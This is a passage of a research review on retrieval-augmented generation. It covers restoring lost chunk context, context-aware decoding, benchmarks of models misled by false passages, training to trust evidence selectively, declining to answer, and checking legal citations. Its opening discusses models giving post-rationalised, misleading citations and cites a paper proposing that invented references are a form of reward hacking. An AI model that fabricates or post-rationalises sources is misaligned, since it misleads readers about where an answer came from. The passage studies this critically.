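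The argument is weakest in assuming that readers take a citation as a claim about where the answer came from. A historian may know a date long before finding a book to cite for it. People don't usually call that dishonest, because the reference is there so that readers can check the date. If readers understand a chatbot's citations the same way, a correct citation does not mislead them, however the model reached its answer. None of these experiments tested what readers take a citation to mean, and Wallat and colleagues say that the effect of misleading citations on trust still needs testing. The Nixon citation is faulty under either interpretation because the passage does not support the claim.

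Training could matter to both views. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) proposes that models learn to invent references because training rewards answers that look supported. If the same pressure produced post-rationalised citations, they would be harder to dismiss as innocent slips, even without evidence that the model believed otherwise. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from Qwen2.5-7B with rewards for correct answers. None cited measurably better than the original model, and one did slightly worse on web text. These results do not settle whether training produces post-rationalised citations, because the rewards ignored citations and so gave the agents no incentive to cite well or to appear well supported.

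The evidence so far is enough to call these citations misleading when a system presents them as the source of its answer, but not enough to show that the models are lying. Wallat and colleagues suggest letting a model cite "model memory" as a source. Readers would then have a more accurate account of where an answer came from, and the lack of an alternative would no longer excuse a model that cited a passage it had not used.

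## Does giving the lost context back correct the errors?

Restoring lost context often helps a system find the right passage, but there is less evidence that it changes how a model interprets it. None of the studies in this section measured whether restored context stops a model from naming the wrong speaker or stating a quoted view as fact. One reason is that developers designed most of these methods to improve search.

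### Context for the retriever, context for the reader

A system can add context to the version of a chunk that the retriever searches, to the version that the model reads, or to both. Context added only for the retriever affects which chunks reach the model, but not the words in them.

Better search alone can still improve answers. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) tested this by adding each document's title to the start of its chunks in the search index, leaving the reader's side of the system unchanged. Answer scores rose for all five models. The models' refusal rate on answerable questions also fell by 5 to 8 percentage points, because more of the relevant evidence reached them.

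Adding context to the index helps when the system would otherwise have missed a passage, but it doesn't directly help when the system finds the passage and the reader misunderstands it. A plain search would probably find the minister's claim that the Selwick dam cannot fail, even without her name attached. But if the index linked the sentence about the inquiry to the dam, the retriever would be more likely to return that sentence with the quotation, and the reader would then have a reason to doubt the minister.

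### Three methods applied to the dam

Choi and colleagues had people rewrite Wikipedia sentences to make sense on their own. These people saw each sentence in its article and first decided whether small edits could make it self-contained. If so, they filled in the missing names and phrases and removed connecting words such as "therefore". About 60% of the sentences needed such edits, 30% could already stand alone, and 10% couldn't be made self-contained with small edits, often because they were part of a story. The last figure would probably be higher for other texts, since Choi and colleagues chose sentences that were mostly easy to rewrite. People took about four minutes per sentence. Choi and colleagues' best model, trained on these examples, usually produced good rewrites, but it was less thorough and accurate than people.

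In the dam article, the minister's second sentence might become "The dam above the Selwick valley has stood for sixty years and will stand for sixty more." This identifies the dam, but it also makes a politician's prediction look like an established fact. Choi and colleagues list six types of edit, and none is meant for naming a speaker. One type adds a phrase that applies to the whole sentence, such as "at the 2018 Cannes Film Festival". "According to Helen Marsh" could be added in the same place, but a developer would have to ask for that attribution.

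**Adding a generated note.** Anthropic calls its version of this method contextual retrieval. It has four steps:

1. Give a language model the whole document and one chunk.
2. Ask for a short description that places the chunk within the document, to improve search.
3. Put the description, usually 50 to 100 tokens long, in front of the chunk.
4. Build the vector index and the keyword index from the combined text.

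For the sentence about a company's revenue growing by 3%, the note names ACME Corp and the second quarter of 2023. For the minister's quotation, a model could write either of these notes:

- "This chunk is from a newspaper article about the safety of the Selwick valley dam."
- "This chunk quotes the water minister, Helen Marsh. Two engineers disagree with her, and an official inquiry found cracks in the dam."

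Both notes would help the retriever, but the reader could learn whose claim it is only from the one that names Marsh. Even that note can't help the reader if the system removes it after the search. Anthropic suggests that answers may improve if the reader also receives the note, clearly separated from the chunk.

**Late chunking.** A system normally cuts a document and then embeds each chunk. Late chunking reverses the order. The embedding model first processes the whole document and produces a vector hₜ for every token t, which depends partly on the surrounding text. The system then marks the chunk boundaries and averages the vectors inside each chunk c. *Context is Gold to find the Gold Passage* (2025) gives the formula, where |c| is the number of tokens in the chunk:

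v(c) = (1/|c|) Σ hₜ, summed over the tokens t in c

The vector for the minister's words would then carry some information about the valley, the minister and perhaps the engineers. The stored text would not change, so the reader would still get two sentences that don't name their speaker.

| Method | What changes for the retriever | What changes for the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting | The text and its vector | The text, if the system passes on the rewrite |
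| Generated note | The text and its vector | The text, if the system passes on the note |
| Late chunking | Only the vector | Nothing |

### What a 67% reduction means

Anthropic tested its notes on computer code, fiction and scientific papers. It counted a retrieval as failed if the relevant material was missing from the top 20 chunks.

| Search method | Failed retrievals | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
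| Plain chunks | 5.7% | – |
| Notes, vector search | 3.7% | 35% |
| Notes, vector and keyword search | 2.9% | 49% |
| Notes, both searches and a reranker | 1.9% | 67% |

Out of 1,000 relevant items, the plain search would miss 57 and the full method would miss 19. Anthropic found that keyword search and reranking each help too, so the notes account for only part of the larger reductions.

These figures do not measure how often a model misread a chunk or credited it to the wrong person. The plain search already found 943 of the 1,000 items, and any misreading of those would not appear in the table.

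### Why newer comparisons disagree

*Context is Gold to find the Gold Passage* introduces ConTEB, a benchmark of eight collections for testing whether a retriever can use the rest of a document. The score, nDCG@10, runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when the right chunk is nearer the top of the first ten results. The researchers made context necessary in three of the collections. For two of them, they had a language model remove the subject's name from almost every chunk, and for the third they wrote questions that were ambiguous without the document's structure. The results look very different from the overall score when those three collections are averaged separately from the other five.

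| Method | Three collections built to need context | Five other collections | All eight | Indexing time per document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chunks | 29.2 | 65.6 | 52.0 | 18 ms |
| Late chunking | 61.7 | 60.6 | 61.0 | 16 ms |
| Generated notes | 81.1 | 67.1 | 72.4 | 1,891 ms |

Both methods helped greatly when the chunk lacked the name or heading that the question depended on. Elsewhere, adding notes raised the score by only 1.5 points, and late chunking lowered it by 5. Most of that loss came from questions about Covid-19 research, where the score fell from 61.7 to 40.0. Those questions tended to share technical terms with the right chunk, so the added context was mostly noise.

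Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar split when they tested late chunking with four embedding models in *Beyond Chunk-Then-Embed*. Late chunking raised the average score by 2.8% to 6.4% in searches across six collections, depending on the embedding model, but lowered the score by 3.8% to 53.2% in searches within single books.

In the searches across collections, a system got credit for finding the right document, whichever chunk had led to it, while in the books it had to find the right passage. Zhou and colleagues suggest that late chunking makes chunks from the same document more alike, which would explain both results. In an article as short as the one about the dam, this similarity could help, because a retriever that can barely distinguish the quotation from the inquiry's findings may return both. In a long report, the retriever would have to pick the rebuttal out of hundreds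 of similar chunks.

Late chunking helped most when the chunks were very small. It raised the score by 16% to 27% when a language model had split the text into single facts, but hardly changed it when the system had cut the text at paragraph breaks. Paragraphs without late chunking still scored higher than single facts with it for all four embedding models, so keeping chunks larger can work better than cutting them small and trying to restore the context.

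*When Is Complex Chunking Worth It?* (Caspari, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) compared eight methods on collections of up to 6 million documents. Generated notes and late chunking rarely did significantly better than plain chunks. The table shows how often one of the embedding models found the relevant document within the first 100 results when searching a million documents.

| Method | Relevant document found |
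|---|---|
| Document title added to each chunk | 94.95% |
| Plain chunks | 94.68% |
| Generated notes | 94.30% |
| Late chunking | 94.00% |

Caspari and colleagues recommend plain chunks as the default and adding titles as a cheap improvement. They estimate that writing notes for 10,000 documents would cost about $10 to $15. On a computer that generates 100 tokens a second, it would take about 11 hours. But they too gave credit for finding the right document, so their test could miss an improvement in finding the right passage within it.

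Laws are a harder case because their clauses often refer to one another by number. *CRAwLeR* (Jalocha and Michelsen, 2026) tested generated notes on Danish and Polish laws, using only questions for which plain vector search and plain keyword search both failed to rank the right chunk in the top ten. With notes, vector search found the right chunk for 55% of the 158 Danish questions and 59% of the 300 Polish ones.

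Notes can therefore recover some clauses that plain search misses. But plain search scores zero on these questions by design, so the result does not show how much notes would help with ordinary legal questions. Jalocha and Michelsen reviewed 28 questions in each language and judged about 80% of them to be sound.

They also dispute the claim in *Context is Gold to find the Gold Passage* that notes are too slow for large collections. A developer pays for the notes once, when indexing the documents, and can spread the cost over every later search. This argument is reasonable for a body of law that rarely changes, but less so for a news archive that grows every hour.

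### When the note is wrong

A generated note can itself be wrong. One Danish clause that Jalocha and Michelsen studied bars appeals against a municipality's decisions "under subsection 1", which covers temporary help for individuals. The model's note instead described general preventive services, and the retriever missed the clause.

The experiment tested only retrieval, so no model answered questions using this note. A model that did could easily apply the ban on appeals to the wrong kind of decision. Without the note, the words "under subsection 1" would at least show that something was missing.

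Jalocha and Michelsen examined eight valid Danish questions on which both kinds of search failed despite the notes. The note described the wrong topic in three cases and was too vague in five. In the Polish failures, the note usually repeated the clause in slightly different words. When they replaced the 235-billion-parameter model that wrote the notes with a 30-billion-parameter one, success fell from 59% to 42% in Polish and from 55% to 40% in Danish. Using a smaller embedding model made almost no difference.

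Notes thus move part of the reading to an earlier stage, where a model can make the same errors. A model that missed the words "Marsh replied" might write that the article "confirms the safety of the Selwick dam". The system would store this note and could reuse it whenever it retrieved the quotation. Wu and Xiao found that a source's own definitions repaired more errors than model-written summaries did, which is another reason to prefer the document's own words.

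Notes can also cause errors in citation checks. If the checker treats the note as part of the chunk, it will approve a claim that appears only in the note and has no human source. If the checker ignores the note, it will reject a correct answer that names Marsh. Checking against the full document avoids both problems.

### Showing the reader more

A system can search small chunks but give the reader the larger section around each one. Nainwani and Baban (2025), in *Search Is Not Retrieval*, describe a design that searches chunks of 100 to 200 tokens, then passes the reader the section each retrieved chunk came from, which is roughly 600 to 1,000 tokens long. If two chunks come from the same section, the reader gets it only once. With the dam article, the reader would receive the whole text, including the minister's name and both reasons for doubt.

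Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *HiChunk*, measured the effect of a more selective version on answers. Their system replaces chunks with their parent section only if three conditions hold:

- The retriever has selected at least two parts of the section.
- Those parts make up at least a third of its length, rising to two thirds as the prompt fills up.
- The section fits in the remaining space.

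The reader model received at most 4,096 tokens with or without merging. On questions whose evidence was spread through a section, merging raised the share of expected facts that Qwen3-32B, an open model, included in its answers from 63.9% to 68.1%. Two smaller models also improved. Part of the gain came from supplying more of the evidence rather than from better reading of the same evidence. On questions that needed only one or two sentences, scores hardly changed.

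This rule might not help with the dam. If the retriever selected only the quotation, the system would have one part of the section instead of two, and about a quarter of its words, so it would supply the quotation without the rest of the section. Because the rule merges only when several parts match the question, it can fail when the rebuttal uses different words from the question. Always supplying the parent section avoids this, but fills the prompt faster.

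**A summary of the document.** In *Mindscape-Aware Retrieval Augmented Generation for Improved Long Context Understanding*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) gave the model answering the questions a summary of the document along with the retrieved chunks. GPT-4o wrote the summary by summarising each chunk of a long text and then combining those summaries into one. One comparison kept the retriever and the chunks the same, so any change in score came from the summary. The table gives average scores for Qwen2.5-72B on five sets of questions, mostly about novels and detective stories.

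| Chunks retrieved | Without the summary | With the summary |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 53.8 | 62.1 |
| 5 | 59.3 | 64.7 |
| 10 | 65.3 | 67.5 |

This is the best evidence here that showing context to the answering model improves its answers. The benefit shrank as the number of chunks grew, which suggests that the extra chunks supplied some of the same information. The model scored 55.6 with the summary and no chunks, so the summary must have contained many of the answers. The improvement therefore does not prove that the model understood the chunks better.

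In *Reconstructing Context*, Merola and Singh (2025) gave a small question-answering model generated notes meant to restore missing context, and found no notable difference in its answers. The test was weak, with only 50 questions and about 300 documents. The texts were also short passages to begin with, so there was little missing context to restore.

A source label with the newspaper's name and the date would help a reader judge how old the claim is. It would also have to include the speaker of each quotation to prevent misattribution.

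In *Metadata, Structure, or Strategy?*, Zerhoudi and Granitzer (2026) compared five levels of added information in more than 24,000 answers from four models, and most additions lowered accuracy. When the prompt told models to use confidence scores attached to the passages, they used them correctly but gave worse answers. These results are a good reason to test source labels before relying on them.

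Supplying the whole document keeps every speaker, definition and rebuttal, but it costs much more to process. The table assumes 20 retrieved chunks of 800 tokens, each from a different 8,000-token document. Anthropic uses the same chunk and document sizes in its cost estimate.

| What the reader receives | Tokens | Would it show that the minister is speaking? |
|---|---|---|
| Chunks only | 16,000 | No |
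| Chunks with a 20-token label for publisher and date | 16,400 | No |
| Chunks with a 100-token note | 18,000 | Only if the note mentions it |
| All 20 documents | 160,000 | Yes |

Anthropic says storing processed text for reuse can cut the cost of a long prompt by up to 90%. This works best when many questions are about the same documents, such as a company's manuals.

A model given the full text may still use it poorly. Li and colleagues compared answers based on whole books with answers based on an average of 2.3 chunks that they had already identified as relevant. The answers based on chunks scored slightly higher, 52.9 against 50.8, although the test covered only 20 books. Attribution drift can also persist. Hagar and colleagues found that Gemini dropped speakers' names that were in its prompt.

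A sensible compromise is to give the reader the original section around each chunk, or the whole document when it is short. This restores the author's words, so it avoids the errors that a generated note can add. It would also have supplied everything missing from the dam quotation.

### The missing test of speakers and stance

The retrieval studies scored whether a system found the right chunk or document, and the studies of answers scored correctness or the share of expected facts. Neither kind of score separately counts answers that name the wrong speaker or present a quoted view as fact.

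The closest test is in the study by Zhou and colleagues. In ArguAna, one of their six collections, a system must find a counterargument to a given argument, which resembles finding the rebuttal to a quoted claim. With fixed-size chunks, late chunking changed the score by −3.3% to +0.9%, depending on the embedding model. But no model had to read the counterargument and decide which side its author was on.

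## Can training, decoding or later checks make models read passages more critically?

Developers can make a model rely more or less on the passages it receives, but they have had less success teaching it which passages deserve trust. Some methods change how the model chooses each word, some change its training, and some check the finished answer. Several methods that improve answers from correct passages also make a model more likely to repeat false passages.

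### Pushing the answer towards the passage

Context-aware decoding (CAD) is meant for models that cling to outdated knowledge. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, give the example of a model that reads that Argentina won the football World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022, yet still answers that the country has won it twice. CAD runs the model with and without the passage, then favours the words that the passage made more likely:

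P′(y) ∝ P(y | passage, question) × [P(y | passage, question) / P(y | question)]^α

Here y is a possible next word, ∝ means the results are rescaled to add up to 1, and α sets the strength of the push. When α = 0, the model writes as usual.

The table applies the formula with α = 1 to invented probabilities. For the Selwick dam, it assumes that the model learned about the cracks in training and then received only the minister's quotation.

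| World Cup wins | Selwick dam | Without the passage | With the passage | After CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two (outdated) | It could fail (true) | 90% | 60% | 20% |
| Three (true) | It cannot fail (false) | 10% | 40% | 80% |

The same arithmetic corrects the outdated answer about the World Cup but replaces the true answer about the dam with a false one.

Shi and colleagues' main test could not reveal this harm because it used Longpre and colleagues' passages with swapped answers and counted the swapped answers as correct. The score of the open model LLaMA-30B rose from 9.6% to 37.7%. Its score with unaltered passages also rose, from 23.8% to 34.0%, so pushing a model towards the passage can help when the passage is right.

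A strong push can also spoil an answer when the passage and the model's memory agree. The formula rewards a word for how many times more likely the passage made it, so an irrelevant word that was extremely unlikely before can overtake the right one. Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2024), in *AdaCAD*, therefore adjust α at every word:

α = JSD(P(· | question), P(· | passage, question))

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more, so the push is strong only when the passage changes the model's prediction a lot. The table shows the accuracy of Llama-3-8B.

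| Method | Passages with swapped answers | Trivia questions | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 47.8% | 85.7% | 60.4% |
| CAD | 77.9% | 40.2% | 49.1% |
| AdaCAD | 62.3% | 82.5% | 62.5% |

AdaCAD avoided most of the damage on trivia questions and kept part of the gain on swapped answers. But most of these tests supplied a passage known to contain the expected answer, and the swapped answers again counted as correct.

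### A disagreement does not show who is right

Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, scored answers against the real world instead. Their benchmark, GRACE, takes questions whose answers are in Wikidata, a public database of facts. The main experiments use 675 questions, each with four versions of the retrieved facts:

- **Right:** the original facts.
- **Incomplete:** a fact needed for the answer is missing.
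- **Wrong:** false copies replace the facts that lead to the answer. One version makes George Washington a child of the Nigerian musician Fela Kuti.
- **Mixed:** both the true facts and the false copies are present.

The question stays the same, so any difference in a model's answers must come from the facts supplied. The score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and declining to answer counts as zero. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's scores. The "plain reader" is the same model with an ordinary prompt that also lets it use its own knowledge.

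| Method | Right | Incomplete | Wrong | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reader | 55.7 | 31.7 | −19.1 | 41.8 |
| CAD | 60.3 | 35.6 | −45.5 | 14.7 |
| AdaCAD | 66.8 | 37.3 | −61.5 | 17.3 |

Pham and Tran tested thirteen existing methods, and none did well with both correct and incorrect facts. AdaCAD had the best score of any method when the facts were correct and one of the worst when they were wrong.

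The harm is clearest for the 267 questions that the model could answer correctly without being given any facts. When given wrong facts for these questions, AdaCAD answered wrongly 69.7% of the time, CAD 47.9% and the plain reader 19.9%. The plain reader usually declined to answer. All three were right only 11% to 13% of the time.

Pham and Tran conclude that the push turned refusals into errors, but differences between the prompts may explain part of the gap. The plain reader's prompt included an instruction not to follow either source blindly and a set reply for insufficient evidence, while CAD and AdaCAD used a different prompt. CAD also gave fewer wrong answers than AdaCAD despite pushing harder, with α fixed at 1 instead of at most 0.69, which is hard to explain if the push alone caused the errors. Running AdaCAD's prompt with no push would separate the two effects.

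When passages contained wrong facts, AdaCAD's α at the first word averaged 0.345 on questions the model could answer alone and 0.343 on those it would have got wrong anyway. The averages are so close because α is a symmetric divergence between the model's word probabilities with and without the passage. Swapping the two sets of probabilities leaves its value unchanged, so it can show that the passage and the model disagree but not which of them is right.

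How good a fixed method is therefore depends on how often the retrieved text is right. If p is the share of questions with right facts and the rest have wrong ones, the expected score is

S(p) = p · S(right) + (1 − p) · S(wrong)

Given the scores in the table, AdaCAD beats the plain reader only if p is above about 79%. That may well hold for a company searching its own checked manuals, but it may not for a system that searches the open web for disputed claims.

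### Stating both sources

Pham and Tran's alternative keeps the two sources apart until the end:

1. The model sees the question and the retrieved facts, and writes short notes on what it knows itself. It does this six times, because it tends to repeat what it knows and vary what it guesses.
2. A small trained network estimates how likely each note is to be true.
3. The model writes an answer in the form "According to the provided information, X. As far as I know, Y."
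4. When the user needs a single answer, a second trained program estimates the probability of each candidate. It then adjusts the candidates that came from the retrieved facts for how often such facts are right.

The adjustment in the last step multiplies a candidate's odds:

new odds = old odds × [p / (1 − p)] / [p₀ / (1 − p₀)]

Here p is the developer's estimate of how often the retrieved facts are right, and p₀ is the share of facts that were right in the program's training data, 25%. Suppose a candidate from the facts has a probability of 30%, or odds of 0.43. If the developer expects 75% of the facts to be right, the odds rise ninefold to 3.86, a probability of 79%. The system answers only if the best candidate is above 50%, because below that a guess would lower the score on average.

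Across all four versions of the facts, the method scored 35.0 with Llama-3.1-8B, while the best existing method scored 27.5. With the larger Qwen3.5-35B, the scores were 45.3 and 29.4. Most of the benefit came from the notes. When given wrong facts, Qwen's plain reader correctly answered only 8.2% of the questions it could answer alone, even though its prompt allowed it to use its own knowledge. With the notes, it answered 67.0% of them correctly.

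The method was less reliable outside GRACE. Pham and Tran registered their predictions and ran it once on ClashEval, a set of 10,942 questions in which 89% of the documents contain an altered answer. With Llama, it scored 21.3 points higher than AdaCAD but lower than a method that ignores the documents. The second trained program was also overconfident on ClashEval, assigning an average probability of 49% to answers that were right 18% of the time. On a test about housing law, a subject the model had learned little about, the method scored 2.0 with Qwen, while the plain reader scored 11.4.

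In the dam example, the two-part answer would present "The dam cannot fail" as something the retrieved text says, which could prevent attribution drift. But it would not name the minister, and its second half would be useful only if the model knew about the cracks. GRACE does not test whether the format helps with quoted views, because its facts have no speakers. The closest evidence on prompts about speakers comes from Gligorić and colleagues, who more than halved GPT-4's false alarms by explaining the difference between making a claim and quoting it.

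Pham and Tran also tried marking each retrieved fact with the model's degree of belief in it. This lowered scores by 1 to 4 points because a low mark could mean either that the fact was false or that the model lacked knowledge of it. Deleting the facts the model rejected worked no better than deleting facts at random.

### Training a model when to trust

Training that only punishes a model for following false text could teach it to ignore all added text, a risk that also applies to removing the "authority" direction from Qwen. Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, built a benchmark called MIST to check for it. MIST puts each of 1,000 questions, mostly about science, mathematics and general knowledge, in four conditions:

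- **Clean:** the question alone.
- **Misleading:** the question with text that supports a plausible wrong answer.
- **Correct:** the question with similar text that supports the right answer.
- **Irrelevant:** the question with related text that does not help.

MIST's main measure is the flip rate, the share of a model's correct answers in the clean condition that become wrong in the misleading one. It was 10.5% for GPT-5.5, 12.0% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 12.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.5's rate was 25.5% when the misleading text looked like a retrieved document and 0% when it looked like a user's opinion. This fits Kumar and Chopra's finding that most models defer more to sources than to users, although MIST used different questions for each kind of text.

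For training, Sun and colleagues looked for questions that a model answered correctly alone but wrongly after misleading text. They paired a correct response r⁺, usually the model's own answer to the clean question, with the wrong response r⁻. They then trained the model to prefer r⁺ in all four conditions, using each condition equally often. The loss to minimise is that of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard way to train on pairs of better and worse responses:

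L = −log σ( β log [P(r⁺ | z) / P₀(r⁺ | z)] − β log [P(r⁻ | z) / P₀(r⁻ | z)] )

Here z is the prompt, P is the model in training, P₀ is the original model, β is a constant, and σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model favours r⁺ over r⁻ more strongly than the original did. The researchers compared this method, called SCOPE, with a prompt warning that added text may be unreliable, and with DPO on misleading examples only.

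| Model and method | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, misleading | Accuracy, correct text | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 94.5% | 62.5% | 98.1% | 35.0% |
| + warning | 92.8% | 80.2% | 96.5% | 18.3% |
| + misleading examples only | 91.7% | 80.5% | 95.4% | 19.1% |
| + SCOPE | 95.0% | 80.7% | 98.1% | 16.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 69.5% | 54.4% | 78.5% | 31.5% |
| + warning | 69.0% | 62.0% | 77.2% | 21.6% |
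| + misleading examples only | 70.9% | 63.3% | 56.4% | 23.3% |
| + SCOPE | 72.0% | 63.1% | 80.0% | 20.6% |

Training Llama on misleading examples alone cut its accuracy with correct text by 22 points, to well below its accuracy with no added text. SCOPE avoided this drop. Without any training, the warning reduced the flip rate nearly as much as SCOPE did, though it lowered accuracy with correct text by 1 to 2 points. For many developers, the warning will be the better place to start.

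The preferred response in SCOPE's training data is the same in all four conditions, so a model could satisfy the training perfectly by ignoring every added text. The benchmark only partly addresses this weakness. It shows that the trained models still used correct text, which raised Llama's accuracy by 8.0 points, compared with 9.0 before training, and Qwen's by 3.1 points, compared with 3.6. But the models were trained on questions they could usually solve alone, and retrieval matters most when a model does not know the answer and so has none of its own to keep.

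### Models that learn to search from the start

Ponkshe, Je and colleagues (2026), in *Search From the Start*, changed an earlier stage of training, when a model first learns language from ordinary documents. They inserted search queries and results into these documents so that the model learned to use the results to predict the text that followed. They compared models trained this way, which they call search-native pretraining, with ordinary models trained using the same amount of computation.

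One test used 1,000 facts from the training documents, together with evidence for either the true value or a false one, such as 1889 instead of 1879 for Albert Einstein's birth. The researchers measured how far each model preferred the true value:

preference = log P(true value) − log P(false value)

Both kinds of model received further training on conversations that included searches. The table shows how far the evidence then moved this preference in the direction the evidence supported.

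| Model size (parameters) | True evidence, ordinary | True evidence, search-native | False evidence, ordinary | False evidence, search-native |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 0.08 | 0.51 | 1.24 | 1.58 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.10 | 0.61 | 1.07 | 1.68 |
| 3.3 billion | 0.08 | 0.48 | 0.95 | 1.23 |

The search-native models responded more to both kinds of evidence, which made them more useful with real search results. On eight sets of questions, the largest answered 39.4% correctly, compared with 36.9% for its ordinary counterpart. But responding more to evidence also makes a model easier to mislead. This trade-off may not be inevitable, because before the further training the search-native models responded no more to false evidence than the ordinary ones did. All of the models were also far smaller than commercial models, which may have more knowledge that contradicts a false passage.

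### Declining to answer

A model that cannot judge a passage could avoid an error by declining to answer, but few systems do this well. According to *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), no system in a recent fact-checking competition scored above 0.1 on claims with insufficient or conflicting evidence.

One simple rule is to decline to answer when the search finds no close match. The system in *Citation-Enforced RAG for Fiscal Document Intelligence* (2026), which answers questions about tax documents, declines when the best chunk's similarity score is below a set threshold. This can catch questions that the collection does not cover, but it would not catch the minister's quotation, which closely matches a question about whether the dam could fail.

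Pham and Tran's rule depends on the estimated probability of the answer instead. Declining below 50% always did better than answering every question, by 3.0 to 5.9 points on GRACE. The right threshold depends on the cost of an error. If a wrong answer does c times as much harm as a right one does good, a system should answer only when its probability of being right is above

c / (1 + c)

For medical advice with c = 9, the threshold is 90%. The threshold works only if the probabilities are accurate, and the ClashEval result shows that they can be far off on unfamiliar text.

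Training can also make a model decline to answer more often. Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, replaced the names of people, places and organisations in the training text with labels such as "PERSON184", so that the model learned few facts about them. With retrieved Wikipedia passages, a small model trained this way declined 19% of one set of general questions, compared with 11% for an ordinary model, and its score rose from 35.7 to 44.9. It also did better when the passage with the answer was missing. But a model that knows little is less able to recognise a false passage, so this approach could make it defer to false passages more.

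### Checking citations afterwards

A separate program can check an answer after the model has written it. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, tested such checks on American legal writing. They took excerpts from court briefs filed before 2022 and inserted five kinds of error: nonexistent cases, wrong case names, wrong page numbers, altered quotations and misstated rulings. They also added some misstated rulings that language models had produced. The checking systems could search the web and CourtListener, a free database of court opinions.

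Three measures describe the results:

- **Recall** is the share of the errors that the system flags.
- **Precision** is the share of its flags that are right.
- **F1** combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only if both are.

| System | Recall | Precision | F1 | For every 100 errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84.4% | 40.8% | 55.0% | 84 found, about 122 false alarms |
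| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 62.8% | 76.1% | 68.8% | 63 found, about 20 false alarms |

GPT-5 found most of the errors, but about six in ten of its flags were wrong. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had a higher F1 score but missed more than a third of the errors. F1 weights precision and recall equally, which may not suit a lawyer, who can check a false alarm in minutes but can be fined for filing an invented case.

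Access to the full opinions improved GPT-5's recall, which was only 58.2% without search tools. With them, it found 95.2% of the quotations altered by only a word or two and 83.2% of the misstated rulings. It found only 52.8% of the wrong page numbers, partly because free copies of opinions often lack the official numbering.

Incomplete databases also caused some of the false alarms. The test included 132 genuine citations that CourtListener could not find. GPT-5 flagged a quarter of them as false, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged two-thirds. A few other flags were probably right but counted as false alarms, since the checks turned up more than ten mistakes by the original human authors.

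False alarms would be a bigger problem in everyday use, where errors are likely to be less common. Liu and colleagues put errors in half of the excerpts from briefs. If 5% had errors instead and GPT-5 raised as many false alarms as before, only about 6% of its flags would be right. A lawyer who had to dismiss about 15 false alarms for every real error might soon stop reading the flags.
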